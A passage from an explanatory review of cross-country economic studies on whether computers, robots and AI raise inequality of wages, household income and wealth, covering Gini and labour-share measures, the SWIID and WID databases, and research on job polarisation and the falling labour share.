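# Automation, AI and Inequality of Income and Wealth: What Cross-Country Studies Find

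## What these studies measure, and why comparing countries is hard

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before. Economists have long asked whether it makes income and wealth more unequal, and one way to study this is to compare countries. If it does, countries that automate quickly should become more unequal than those that automate slowly, other things being equal. Economists first made such comparisons for computers, then for industrial robots, and more recently for artificial intelligence (AI). Their data include household surveys, tax records, counts of robots in factories and, in the newest work, logs of what people ask AI systems to do.

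Comparing countries is hard because "inequality" covers several quantities that can move in opposite directions, and economists' measures of technology agree only loosely. Countries also differ in their taxes, schools, unions and trade, and some of these change at the same time as automation spreads.

### Wages, household income, wealth and the gap between countries

Wage inequality is the spread of pay among people who have jobs. Household income adds up what all the members of a household receive, including wages, business profits, interest, rent, pensions and benefits. Economists call it market income before taxes and benefits, and disposable income after them. Wealth is what a household owns minus what it owes, measured on a given date rather than over a year like income. The gap between countries is the difference in their average incomes. The gap between Kenya and the United States,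 for example, can widen while inequality within both countries falls.

The same technology can affect inequality of wages, household income and wealth differently. Suppose new software takes over much of clerks' work and their pay falls relative to managers' pay, so wage inequality rises. If many clerks live with better-paid partners, inequality of household market income rises less than wage inequality. If the government also taxes managers and tops up clerks' incomes, inequality of disposable income rises less still. If the clerks lose their jobs altogether, they drop out of the wage statistics, and measured wage inequality may even fall. Wealth responds slowly through household saving, or very quickly through the software company's share price.

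The commonest summary of any of these distributions is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all households have the same and close to 1 when one household has everything. To compute it, take the gap between every two households, average the gaps, and divide by twice the mean:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × mean)

Here n is the number of households and x is the income or wealth of each. If five households have yearly incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, the mean is 40 and the gaps between the ten possible pairs add up to 400. The double sum counts each pair twice, which makes 800, and the divisor is 2 × 25 × 40 = 2,000, so the Gini is 0.40. If the same households have wealth of 0, 0, 20, 80 and 400, the mean is 100, the gaps add up to 1,760, and the Gini is 3,520 / 5,000, or about 0.70.

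A top share is the part of all income or wealth that goes to a top group. In the example, the richest fifth is a single household, with 50 per cent of the income and 80 per cent of the wealth. Euronews (2025) reported European Central Bank figures showing that in early 2025 the richest tenth of euro-area households held 57.4 per cent of net wealth and the poorer half about 5 per cent. Top shares reflect changes among the rich that barely move a Gini, but they don't reflect changes among everyone else. Some households owe more than they own, so their wealth is negative, and enough negative values can push the Gini for wealth above 1. In the 22 countries covered by the OECD paper *Distribution of household wealth in line with national accounts*, the poorest fifth often has negative wealth.

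The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. It measures how income is split by type, not by household. If 130 of the 200 units of income in the example are wages and the other 70 are profits, interest and rent, the labour share is 65 per cent. A shift of 10 units from wages to profits lowers it to 60 per cent. Whether household inequality then rises depends on who owns the firms, which the labour share does not measure.

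The same five households also show why a result on income does not carry over to wealth. If 10 of yearly income moves from the highest-earning household to the lowest-earning one, the income Gini drops from 0.40 to 0.32, but wealth that day does not change. If the assets of the wealthiest household rise in price from 400 to 600, the wealth Gini rises to 0.73 without any change in wages. Households may also rank differently by income and by wealth. The one that earns 100 could be a young surgeon with no savings.

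A country can rank low in income inequality and high in wealth inequality. In *The Wealth Inequality of Nations*, Pfeffer and Waitkus (2020) computed Gini coefficients for income and wealth in fifteen rich countries, using harmonised national data on working-age households. Sweden had the lowest income Gini, 0.264, and the second-highest wealth Gini, 0.868. Germany and Italy had nearly the same income Gini, about 0.34, but their wealth Ginis were 0.776 and 0.596. Pfeffer and Waitkus traced most of the variation in wealth inequality to the distribution of housing equity, the value of homes minus the mortgages on them. Their data leave out public pension rights, and including them would probably make Sweden look more equal. Household surveys also miss the very rich. Neither omission seems large enough to explain why the two rankings differ so much.

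### Five ways to measure technology

Economists have measured the technology side of the comparison in at least five ways. Four are meant to capture adoption, the actual use of a technology. The other, job exposure, is the degree to which a technology could do or change the tasks in a job, whether or not anyone uses it.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computer capital | Value of the computers and software that firms own, often per worker | Computer prices fall so fast that the value depends on how statisticians adjust for quality |
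| Robots per worker | Industrial robots in place per thousand workers | Counts a small robot and a large one alike, and leaves out software |
| AI investment | Money that goes into AI companies, software or equipment | The money may go to a firm whose customers are mostly abroad |
| Job exposure | Share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up | Holds no information on actual use |
| Recorded use | Logged requests to an AI system, or survey answers about use | One company's logs leave out the users of its rivals |

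Massenkoff and McCrory (March 2026) at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, found that exposure can far exceed adoption. They measured exposure with scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. They measured adoption with Anthropic's records of what people do with Claude, and counted a task as covered if it appeared often enough in work settings. They gave full weight to full automation and half weight to assistance. In computer and mathematical occupations, models could speed up 94 per cent of tasks, but recorded use covered 33 per cent.

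Use can fall short of exposure because the model is not good enough at the task in practice, the law forbids its use, the firm lacks the software to connect it, or a person has to check every result. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills at a pharmacy, which scores 1 for exposure but never appeared in the usage data. The 33 per cent figure is rough because it covers only one company's users. The 94 per cent figure is based on what models could do in early 2023, so it is probably too low for the models of 2026. Exposure is a poor guide to how much AI is used but a good guide to where it is used, since 97 per cent of the tasks in the usage records were ones that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible.

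Exposure scores of this kind are also hard to compare across countries because they start from descriptions of about 800 occupations in the United States. An economist who applies them to India assumes that an Indian bookkeeper does the same tasks as an American one, with the same equipment. Differences in exposure between countries then come only from the mix of jobs, so a country with many office workers counts as highly exposed even if few of its firms have bought any AI.

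### The country panel

With a measure of inequality and a measure of technology in hand, the usual next step is a country panel, a data set with many countries over many years. The basic regression is:

inequality = b × technology + controls + country effect + year effect + error

Each row of the data is one country in one year. For Denmark in 2005, for example, the left side might be the Gini of disposable income, and technology might be the number of robots per thousand workers. Researchers want to estimate the coefficient b, which is the change in inequality associated with one more unit of technology after accounting for the other terms. Controls are measured factors that may also affect inequality, such as unemployment, education or imports. The country effect is a separate constant for each country, and the year effect is a separate constant for each year. Economists call these fixed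 effects. The error is the part of inequality that the other terms don't explain.

Invented numbers for two countries show what the fixed effects do. In country A, robots per thousand workers rise from 2 to 6 and the Gini from 0.26 to 0.29. In country B, robots rise from 1 to 2 and the Gini from 0.40 to 0.415. The four points slope downward when plotted together, because A has more robots and less inequality. But A was more equal from the start, perhaps for reasons a century old. The country effects remove that permanent difference and leave only the changes, which are 4 more robots and 0.03 more Gini in A, and 1 more robot and 0.015 more Gini in B. The year effect removes any part of the rise that is common to both countries, say from a world recession. A gained 3 more robots than B and its Gini rose by 0.015 more, so b is 0.005, which is positive even though the plotted points slope downward.

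Fixed effects therefore remove the influence of anything about a country that stays the same and anything that affects all countries equally in a given year. They also discard all the information in the lasting differences between countries, so the estimate of b depends on changes within countries, which are often small. A technology measure that hardly changes over time, such as an exposure score fixed in one year, has almost no variation left for estimating b.

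Fixed effects also don't show whether automation affects inequality or inequality affects automation. Where unions raise low wages, inequality is lower and firms have more reason to replace workers with machines. Low inequality then leads to more automation, which economists call reverse causation. This makes b too low, possibly negative, even if every robot raises inequality a little. The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that affects inequality only by changing how much firms automate. The robot studies of the 2010s relied heavily on instruments.

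Omitted causes create a similar problem. A country may open its market to cheap imports while its factories are installing robots, and both may lower the wages of the same workers. Its government may, in the same budget, cut taxes on investment, which encourages firms to buy machines, and cut the top rate of income tax, which raises the disposable income of the rich. The country effect cannot remove the influence of these changes because they happen over time, and the year effect cannot because other countries did not make them. Controls help where good data exist, but they can mislead if the factor held constant is itself a result of the technology. Controlling for union membership, for instance, removes any effect that robots have by weakening unions.

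Cross-country studies also have few independent cases. Twenty-five countries over twenty years make 500 rows of data, but the independent evidence is closer to 25 cases than to 500, because each country changes little from one year to the next and countries such as Denmark and Sweden share many of the same shocks. Most studies now allow for this by computing the uncertainty country by country, though the correction is unreliable when there are few countries. With so few cases, one unusual country can also decide the result. In Pfeffer and Waitkus's data, the correlation between income and wealth Ginis is −0.41 across fourteen countries and 0.17 when the United States is added. The correlation between the top 5 per cent's shares of income and wealth rises from −0.03 to 0.72.

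### Where the inequality figures come from

The fourth difficulty with the country panel is measurement error, which for income inequality starts with definitions. Jenkins (2014), in *World Income Inequality Databases*, lists the choices behind any published Gini: income or consumption, before or after tax, over a week or a year, for a household or a tax unit, with or without an adjustment for family size. Official figures in Europe usually use disposable income, while the US Census Bureau uses income before tax. The adjustment for family size also varies. A common European scale counts the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3, so it divides the income of a couple with two children by 2.1. Another common rule divides income by the square root of household size, which is 2 for the same family.

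Small discrepancies matter here because inequality changes slowly. Jenkins treats a difference of two percentage points between two Ginis as worth investigating, because a country's Gini rarely changes by that much in a year. A panel with country effects depends on changes of about this size. Random error in the Gini would only make b less certain, and random error in the technology measure would pull b towards zero. But Jenkins suspects that the errors in world inequality data are not random and that their size varies with the true level of inequality, which can push b in either direction.

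The databases differ in how they calculate inequality. Ferreira, Lustig and Teles (2015), in *Appraising Cross-National Income Inequality Databases*, sorted eight of them into three groups. Five use microdata, the records of individual households. Among these, the Luxembourg Income Study (LIS) recodes national surveys to one definition, while the OECD's Income Distribution Database uses figures that national data providers calculate from a common questionnaire. Both cover mainly rich countries. The World Bank's PovcalNet covered far more countries but mixed income data with consumption data, and consumption is usually more evenly spread than income. Country effects can adjust for that difference, as long as no country switches between the two measures partway through the data.

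Two of the eight are collections of Ginis that other people computed. The larger is the World Income Inequality Database (WIID) of UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's institute for development economics. It often has several entries for the same country and year, so the user has to choose among them. The *WIID User Guide* (2023) acknowledges that this choice can change both the levels and the trends.

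The remaining database, the *Standardized World Income Inequality Database* (SWIID), consists of imputed values, which are estimates from a statistical model. The political scientist Frederick Solt maintains it. Version 9.92, from April 2026, has Gini coefficients of market and disposable income for 199 countries. This wide coverage makes it attractive for studies that follow many countries over time.

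The method relies mainly on ratios between different types of Gini. Suppose a country has a Gini of 0.45 for income before tax in some year and no figure for disposable income. If the disposable Gini in comparable countries or nearby years is usually 0.8 times the pre-tax one, the model fills in 0.36. In version 4.0, which Jenkins examined, the model did this for about twenty types of series, used LIS as the standard, smoothed most results with a five-year moving average and published 100 possible values for each country and year. The spread among these values, which was 75 percentage points for Kenya in 1964, measures the uncertainty of the estimate.

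A careful user runs the regression once on each of the M sets of values and averages the M estimates of b. The variance of that average is W + (1 + 1/M) × B, where W is the ordinary sampling variance and B is the variance of b between the sets. When Jenkins tried this on rich countries, B added very little. Bias is the bigger worry, because the gap between market and disposable inequality changes when governments change taxes, and a constant ratio assumes that no such changes occur within each group of observations. In the imputed rows, an economist testing whether taxes and benefits offset the effect of robots would be estimating part of the model's own assumption. The smoothing also flattened real movements in inequality, and for Britain it understated the rise between 1977 and 1990.

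Solt has since rebuilt SWIID. Solt (2020), in *Measuring Income Inequality Across Countries and Over Time*, tested the new version by withholding LIS figures and checking how well the model predicted them. This is a fair test for countries that LIS covers, but it is less informative about countries with hardly any surveys, where imputation is most needed. Ferreira and colleagues report that, for sub-Saharan Africa, an older edition of WIID had 350 observations, of which its compilers rated five as high quality, while SWIID at the time offered 934. When they compared series for the same country across databases, the correlation was below 0.5 in 43 of 254 cases.

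The choice of countries can change a regression's results, as Jenkins found when he tested a different question, whether unemployment and inflation go with higher inequality. With SWIID data for 31 advanced economies, neither had a statistically significant coefficient. With the same equation, the coefficient on unemployment doubled to 0.34 and became significant when he kept only the 23 countries that had joined the OECD before 1990, and it was 0.43 among the fifteen older members of the European Union. The results changed much less when he kept the same countries and years and changed only the source of the Ginis, so readers of any country panel should probably check the list of countries before the database.

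The World Inequality Database (WID), run by a group of economists around the Paris School of Economics, is the main source for top income and wealth shares. *WID Income and Wealth Distributional Series Updated and Extended Coverage, 1800-2024* (Arias-Osorio, Bauluz and colleagues, 2025) describes yearly series for 216 countries and jurisdictions since 1980. As of June 2026, fifteen countries had neither survey nor tax data, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Inequality Transparency Index*. The lab assigns them the inequality of similar countries, chosen by region, average income or political system.

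Wealth data have wider gaps than income data. Where a country has no wealth data, Arias-Osorio and colleagues infer its wealth distribution from its income distribution, because in countries that have both, the top 10 per cent's share of income strongly predicts its share of wealth. This fits poorly with the weak or negative relation that Pfeffer and Waitkus found outside the United States. The two sets of data differ in the countries they include, the top group they use and how well they capture the rich, and any of these differences might explain the disagreement. WID's longer time span does not explain it, since the relation in WID also holds for 1980 to 2024 alone. In a panel that includes countries whose wealth shares were inferred this way, an effect of technology on income shares will also appear as an effect on wealth shares, even if the distribution of wealth in those countries did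 not change.

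## Computers, trade and wages: the first country comparisons, to 2013

By the 1990s most economists who studied pay believed that computers were raising the demand for skilled workers. Their main evidence came from the United States. The number of college graduates there had grown for decades, which should have lowered their pay relative to everyone else's, but their pay advantage grew after 1980. By 2008 the average college graduate earned 97 per cent more than the average high-school graduate, according to Acemoglu and Autor (2011).

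Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy had in 1992 described this gap as a race between the supply of skilled workers and the demand for them. With their estimate of how easily employers swap one kind of worker for the other, the race looks like this:

log(graduate wage / other wage) = demand − (1/1.4) × log(graduates / other workers)

Suppose a country goes from 20 graduates per 100 other workers to 30. If demand does not change, the formula implies that graduates' relative wage falls by about 25 per cent, for example from 1.6 times other workers' pay to 1.2 times. If their relative wage instead rises to 1.8 times, demand must have made it half as high again as the 1.2 expected from supply alone.

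Demand in this formula is whatever is left after accounting for supply, so it includes the effect of computers and of anything else that raised graduates' relative pay. In the United States in the 1980s, unions were shrinking, the minimum wage was losing value and imports from poorer countries were growing. Economists therefore turned to other countries, where computers became cheaper at the same time but unions, minimum wages and taxes differed. If the same shift towards graduates occurred in Denmark and Japan, American policy could hardly be the reason. Trade is harder to rule out, because all rich countries were buying more from the same low-wage exporters.

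### From skills to tasks

In the 1990s view, known as skill-biased technological change, firms buy more computers as prices fall. Computers make engineers much more productive but labourers hardly more productive, so demand for educated workers rises. Their relative pay then rises too, unless schools and universities supply them fast enough. On this account, each step up in education should raise pay by more than before, so the pay gap should widen between high-school graduates and dropouts as well as between college and high-school graduates.

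American pay fitted this pattern only until about 1990. David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney found that the gap between top and middle earners kept widening after that, while the gap between middle and bottom earners stayed about the same.

Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had offered an explanation in 2003, which economists now call routine-biased technological change. They looked at tasks instead of people. A computer can take over a task if a programmer can write down the rules for it, as with checking forms or repeating a movement on an assembly line. It helps people with analytical work, such as consultants and doctors. It does little for or against cleaners and taxi drivers, whose work is manual but hard to reduce to rules. (Generative AI can do some of the high-wage tasks that this account treats as safe.)

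In a hypothetical insurance office, ten clerks each work 40 hours a week at $20 an hour. Each policy takes three hours of checking forms and one hour of talking to the customer, so they produce 100 policies a week at a labour cost of $80 each. Software then takes over the forms for $10 a policy, reducing the combined cost of labour and software to $30 a policy. If lower prices double sales, the office produces 200 policies a week with only five clerks. Sales would have to quadruple for the office to still need all ten.

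The clerks' wage depends on how many people can do the remaining task, talking to customers. If most people can, the five who lost their jobs compete for the posts that are left, and the wage might fall to $18. If the task takes years of experience that only four of the ten have, the office has to bid for a fifth, and the wage might rise to $24.

Many rule-based jobs in offices and factories pay close to the middle wage. Routine-biased change should therefore reduce the number of middle-wage jobs relative to the best-paid and worst-paid jobs, a pattern called job polarisation. Polarisation need not raise wages at the bottom, because some displaced workers will look for low-paid jobs.

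### Evidence for a shrinking middle

Michaels, Natraj and Van Reenen (2010), in *Has ICT Polarized Skill Demand?*, tested this on the United States, Japan and nine western European countries between 1980 and 2004. They used 208 country-industry pairs, such as banking in Denmark, and measured how much of each industry's total pay went to workers with high, middle and low education. Their regression was:

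change in a group's share of pay = b × change in computer capital / value added + controls + country effect + error

Computer capital here includes software and communications equipment. Value added is an industry's output minus what it buys from other firms. The country effect removes anything that raised graduates' share equally in all of a country's industries, such as a new union law or more university places, so the remaining comparison is between industries.

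An increase of one percentage point in computer capital relative to value added was associated with a rise of about 0.5 points in the share of pay going to the highly educated, and a fall of 0.8 points in the share going to the middle group, mostly people who had finished secondary school. The share going to the least educated had no significant relation to computer capital. Simpler regressions, run separately for each country, gave a negative coefficient for the middle group in all eleven countries.

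The effect is moderate. Graduates' average share of pay rose from 14.3 to 24.3 per cent, and computers account for about a tenth of that rise in the ordinary estimates. The figure is about a quarter when Michaels and colleagues use each American industry's computer capital in 1980 as an instrument. They reason that industries with the most use for computers gained most when computer prices collapsed. The instrument corrects for errors in the computer data, which pull b towards zero. But it cannot separate the effect of computers from other causes of graduate hiring. Finance, for example, computerised early and may have hired graduates for other reasons, such as deregulation.

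When Michaels and colleagues added an effect for each industry, so that Danish banks were in effect compared with Spanish banks, none of the coefficients was significant. The same industries had moved towards graduates everywhere. This is evidence against national policy as the cause, but any worldwide change in those industries could produce the same result. Michaels and colleagues call their findings "conditional correlations", which seems right.

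Goos, Manning and Salomons (2011), in *Explaining Job Polarization*, looked at jobs instead of education. They used labour force surveys from 16 European countries for 1993 to 2006 and ranked 21 occupations by average wage. The share of hours worked in the four lowest-paid occupations rose by 1.6 percentage points, the share in the nine middle ones fell by 7.8, and the share in the eight highest-paid rose by 6.2. The lowest-paid group grew relative to the middle in every country, and the highest-paid group did so everywhere except Portugal. In the published version, Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014) extended the data to 2010 and again found polarisation across the 16 countries.

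To explain the shift, they used American job descriptions to score how routine each occupation's tasks are. An occupation one standard deviation more routine than another grew 1.5 per cent more slowly each year, a gap of about 18 per cent over thirteen years. They also allowed for the effect of lower prices on sales. In the insurance office, cheaper policies bring more work for the remaining clerks and also for claims assessors, whose tasks the software does not affect. With these effects, technology and offshoring all included, the model predicts 5.7 of the 7.8 points lost in the middle and 5.0 of the 6.2 gained at the top, but only 0.6 of the 1.6 gained at the bottom.

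The regression includes no measure of computers, which is its weak point. It represents technology by multiplying the routine score by a time trend, on the assumption that machines improve fastest at routine work. Anything else that steadily reduced clerical and factory jobs would therefore count as technology too. The score is also the same in every country, so the study shows a common European pattern but does not test whether jobs polarised more in countries with more computers.

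### Technology against trade

The most obvious rival cause is trade, including offshoring, in which a firm moves part of its production abroad. In the 11-country data, industries that traded more also shifted pay from the middle group to graduates. But when Michaels and colleagues controlled for spending on research and development, the coefficient on trade for graduates fell from 0.50 to 0.24 and was no longer statistically significant. It fell nearly to zero when they added computer capital. The offshoring result was slightly more robust but also lost significance.

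This evidence favours technology over trade as the explanation only if trade does not itself lead firms to computerise. If a Spanish textile firm buys design software because Chinese imports have undercut its cheaper lines, the regression will attribute to the software an effect that began with trade. Michaels and colleagues acknowledge this. Technology also makes trade possible, since a bank can hardly move its back office to India without cheap communications.

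Comparing occupations makes it easier to separate the effects of automation and offshoring, because some jobs are exposed to only one of them. Machines can take over parts of a driver's or a building worker's routine, but employers cannot move those jobs abroad. Engineering jobs can move abroad but have little routine work for machines to take over. Goos and colleagues measured offshoring from 415 news reports of European companies moving jobs abroad, and found that the effect of routine tasks hardly changed when they included this measure. The effect of offshoring was smaller, and shrank further once they controlled for routine tasks. The separation is incomplete, though. In the appendix to the published article, they report a correlation of 0.46 between routineness and another measure of how easily a job can move abroad.

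*Good Jobs, Bad Jobs* (Lake and Millimet, 2018) provides some independent support from local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2010. Exposure to routine-biased technological change could explain why middle-quality jobs declined relative to better and worse ones, while exposure to Chinese imports, if anything, worked against this polarisation.

Unlike these studies, a 2013 paper by Florence Jaumotte, Subir Lall and Chris Papageorgiou of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) measures household inequality, using a panel of 20 developed and 31 developing countries from 1981 to 2003. The paper relates the Gini coefficient to computers' share of all physical capital and to measures of trade and foreign finance, with country and year effects. Its controls include education, bank credit and the shares of workers in farming and industry.

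| One standard deviation more of | Associated change in the Gini |
|---|---|
| Computers' share of capital | +2.9% |
| Foreign direct investment received, relative to GDP | +2.9% |
| Bank credit to the private sector, relative to GDP | +2.8% |
| Exports, relative to GDP | −3.4% |

These are proportional changes, so a 2.9 per cent increase takes a Gini of 0.400 to about 0.412. Trade and foreign investment had opposite effects on inequality, which nearly cancelled out. The average Gini rose by 0.42 per cent a year over the period. Jaumotte and her co-authors attributed increases of 0.74 per cent a year to technology and 0.08 per cent to globalisation, partly offset by education, the move out of farming and other factors. In the developed countries, globalisation contributed more, at 0.25 percentage points of a yearly rise of 0.65 per cent.

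The finding that technology outweighed globalisation rests on thin evidence. The panel has about five Gini observations per country, and 16 of the 31 developing countries measured consumption instead of income. In the main regression, the technology coefficient was significant only at the 10 per cent level. It held up without the globalisation measures and was larger in a comparison of only each country's first and last observations. But the study used instruments for exports and foreign investment and none for technology, so omitted causes could bias the technology estimate.

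The split between technology and globalisation is also uncertain. Because the regression includes year effects, its coefficient comes from countries where computers spread unusually fast or slowly. The calculation of 0.74 applies that coefficient to the whole rise in computers, including the part common to all countries, whose effect the regression does not test separately. The two causes overlap too, since foreign investment, which they count as globalisation, went mainly into sectors with advanced technology and skilled staff. They describe their results as suggestive. Six years later Nolan, Richiardi and Valenzuela (2019), in *The Drivers of Income Inequality in Rich Countries*, still called the relative weight of technology and globalisation "hotly contested".

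### The same computers, different inequality

Wage inequality rose less in continental Europe than in the United States, and among the largest advanced economies in the IMF data, the Gini coefficient fell only in France. If computers shifted demand in the same way everywhere, inequality should have risen similarly across countries.

A fall in demand for workers can reduce either their pay or their hours. Michaels and colleagues found similar shifts away from the middle group in continental Europe and in their full sample, but some evidence that wages adjusted more in the United States and hours adjusted more in Europe. Goos and colleagues found no clear relation between how routine a European occupation was and how fast its wage grew. They point to minimum wages and collective bargaining, which stop employers from cutting pay in jobs that machines could do.

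In the insurance office, a union agreement might hold the wage at $20. The clerks who stay would be no worse off, but those who leave may have trouble finding work. A country that trains graduates quickly can also keep the pay gap steady while demand for them rises. A panel that estimates one coefficient for all countries averages over these differences, so the average effect of computers on the Gini could be small even if the effect is large where wages are flexible.

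### Later re-examinations

Researchers have since questioned whether employment really shifted from middle-wage occupations to low- and high-wage ones. In *Is Employment Polarization Informative About Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, Hunt and Nunn traced the apparent growth of low-wage occupations in the United States before 2002 to changes in the official occupation codes. Without those changes, the low-wage share rose only from 2002 to 2012. They consider this too late for computers to explain both polarisation and the rise in wage inequality, which began decades earlier. In a summary for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, they add that a person's wage is only weakly linked to the average for their occupation, so counting jobs by occupation misses much of wage inequality.

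In Europe, the result depends partly on how researchers group jobs. Using the same three job groups as Goos and colleagues, the think tank FEPS also found polarisation in all the older EU countries and Norway, though it was slowing. A column on the economics site VoxEU divided jobs into fifths by rank and found upgrading, meaning growth concentrated at the top. In Germany, Spain and Sweden, the top fifth gained more jobs between 1992 and 2015 than the bottom three-fifths combined, and only Britain came close to polarisation. The two findings are closer than they sound, because Goos and colleagues' figures also show the top group growing about four times as much as the bottom.

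The choice of industries may also affect whether a study finds polarisation. *Employment shifts in Europe from 1997 to 2021* (Torrejón Pérez, Hurley and colleagues, 2023) found that in eight EU countries after 2011, job growth was polarised in private services, while public services added mostly better jobs. Goos and colleagues left out public administration and education, although they report that this did not explain their results for the earlier period.

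A more serious challenge concerns the mechanism. *Routine-biased technical change and job polarization in Europe*, which covers 1995 to 2007, measures tasks differently and finds that routine work is not concentrated in middle-wage jobs. If so, routine-biased and skill-biased technical change make much the same prediction, that jobs will grow at the top, and polarisation needs another explanation. An article in Social Europe suggests labour-market deregulation, since polarisation, where it occurred, tended to coincide with deregulation in the 1990s and early 2000s. This is also only a correlation, but deregulation would help to explain why the pattern varied so much among countries adopting the same computer technology.

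## Labour's share of national income: the debate of 2013 to 2020

Comparing clerks' pay with managers' pay cannot show income moving from workers as a whole to the owners of machines and software. Before the hypothetical insurance office adopted the software, clerks' wages made up the whole $80 cost of a policy. Afterwards a policy cost $30, of which $20 went to the clerks and $10, which would not appear in any study of wages, went to the software company.

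Economists had reason to ignore shifts in income between labour and capital, because the labour share of national income hardly changed for most of the twentieth century despite enormous technical progress. John Maynard Keynes called this stability "a bit of a miracle" in 1939, and after Nicholas Kaldor's work in the 1950s most economic models included it as an assumption. If the labour share is constant, the incomes of owners and workers as groups grow at the same rate, so new technology can widen gaps only within each group. By 2013 the labour share had been falling in many countries for about thirty years, which cast doubt on the assumption.

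### A fall in most countries

Karabarbounis and Neiman (2013), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, collected figures for 59 countries with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012. They concentrated on the corporate sector, where the labour share is companies' wage bills divided by their value added, because companies record wages separately. For a shopkeeper, statisticians have to guess how much income is pay for work and how much is a return on the shop.

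The corporate labour share, weighted by the size of each economy, fell from about 64 per cent in 1975 to about 59 per cent. It fell in 42 countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Germany, and rose in 17. Trade with poorer countries does not explain the fall well. If Chinese competition had pushed rich countries out of labour-intensive industries, the fall would have come from some industries shrinking and others growing, but more than 90 per cent of it occurred within industries in the countries with industry data. The labour share also fell in China, India and Mexico, where simple trade theory predicts a rise.

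Karabarbounis and Neiman looked instead at the price of investment goods, such as machines and computers, which fell by about 25 per cent relative to consumer goods. They attributed 2.6 points of the 5-point decline in labour's share to this fall in price.

### Cheaper machines and the elasticity of substitution

Cheaper machines do not automatically lower the labour share. A firm pays less for each machine but buys more of them, and its total spending on capital can go either way. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms replace labour with capital when their relative price changes:

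capital cost / labour cost = constant × (price of capital / wage)^(1 − σ)

Suppose labour receives 65 per cent of national income and capital receives the rest, so capital's total income is 0.538 times labour's. Now suppose the price of capital falls by 25 per cent relative to wages.

| Elasticity σ | Capital per hour of work | Capital cost / labour cost | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +26% | 0.508 | 66.3% |
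| 1 | +33% | 0.538 | 65.0% |
| 1.25 | +43% | 0.579 | 63.3% |

When capital becomes cheaper and the elasticity is above 1, firms buy so much more capital that their spending on it rises relative to their wage bill. If the elasticity is below 1, cheaper capital raises the labour share. Karabarbounis and Neiman's figure of 2.6 points is larger than the 1.7 in the last row because they measure the price of capital relative to consumer goods. Wages rise in their model, so the price of capital falls further relative to wages than to consumer goods.

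They estimated the elasticity by comparing long-run trends across countries:

scaled trend in labour share = constant + (σ − 1) × trend in price of investment goods + error

The labour share fell further in countries where the price of investment goods fell faster, and the estimate is based on this difference. The worldwide fall in both does not affect it, because the constant absorbs changes common to all countries. The preferred estimate, from 58 countries, was 1.25. Six versions with different data gave values from 1.17 to 1.49.

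Karabarbounis and Neiman acknowledge that most earlier estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were below 1. In *Trends in Factor Shares*, a later NBER summary of their research, they defend their estimate of 1.25 by pointing out that it comes from differences in trends between countries and industries. The earlier studies mostly followed prices and income shares within one country over time. This defence is reasonable because firms take years to replace equipment, so yearly data may miss much of the adjustment.

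But the estimate is fragile. When Karabarbounis and Neiman used the labour share of the whole economy instead of the corporate sector, the link with investment prices was no longer statistically significant. Investment prices also depend on more than technology. A country that cuts tariffs gets cheaper imported machines, but it also exposes its workers to foreign competition, and the regression's estimate for cheaper machines would include both effects.

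The formula also assumes that machines have become cheaper but can do only the same tasks as before. In the models of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the labour share falls when machines take over tasks that people used to do and recovers when new tasks for people appear. Such automation can lower the labour share even if the elasticity is below 1.

### Productivity, jobs and routine work

In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) avoided the elasticity by studying technical progress of every kind. They measured it by total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after accounting for growth in labour and capital, using data on 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. Statisticians use the labour share to calculate productivity, so the two could move together for purely arithmetical reasons. They therefore replaced each industry's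 productivity growth in a given country with the average for the same industry in the other countries.

They then added up the effects in the industry itself and elsewhere in the economy. The table shows the predicted annual change from productivity growth.

| Where the effect occurs | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| In the industry itself | −0.22% | −0.14% |
| In industries that buy from it | +0.35% | −0.01% |
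| In industries that sell to it | +0.05% | −0.06% |
| Through higher incomes and spending | +0.30% | −0.02% |
| Through industries growing or shrinking | – | −0.05% |
| Total | +0.48% | −0.27% |

Industries with fast productivity growth lost jobs, but other industries gained more jobs than these lost. The labour share did not recover in the same way. Its predicted fall over 37 years is about 10 per cent, or 6 percentage points from a starting level of 67 per cent.

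In the 1970s, productivity growth had no significant relation to an industry's labour share. A negative relation first appeared in the 1980s, which is consistent with technology having become more labour-replacing. But the model predicts that the labour share would fall by only 0.23 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007, when it actually fell by 0.86 per cent a year. Autor and Salomons do not explain why the decline accelerated.

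Two economists criticised the method in comments published with the article. John Haltiwanger pointed out that 45 per cent of American industries had negative productivity growth over the whole period. Technology rarely goes backwards, so measured productivity growth must also reflect factors such as regulation or data errors. Richard Rogerson considered the results useful correlations but not credible estimates of cause and effect. Autor and Salomons say that they cannot separate automation from other sources of productivity growth, which limits what their result implies about machines replacing people.

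The IMF came closer to measuring automation by also considering the kinds of jobs that people do. In a chapter of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2017*, Dao, Das and colleagues (2017) found that the labour share fell between 1991 and 2014 in 29 of the 50 largest economies. For advanced economies, they attributed about half of the fall to technology, which they measured by the price of investment goods and how common routine jobs were at the start. For the same drop in the price of investment goods, the labour share fell about four times as much in economies with many routine jobs as in those with few. Middle-skilled workers lost most, in line with the evidence on job polarisation.

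Dao and colleagues found no discernible effect of technology on labour's share in emerging economies as a group. Investment goods had become only slightly cheaper there, and fewer people did routine work than in advanced economies. The main factor was participation in global value chains, in which firms split production among several countries. In China, however, most of the fall in labour's share came from people leaving farming for other industries.

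These results suggest that it may be a mistake to look for one worldwide elasticity. Cheaper machines replace people where machines can do much of the work, but elsewhere firms still need workers to operate them, and the labour share may hold steady or rise. Dao and colleagues also caution that the effects of technology and trade cannot be fully separated.

### Housing, the self-employed and depreciation

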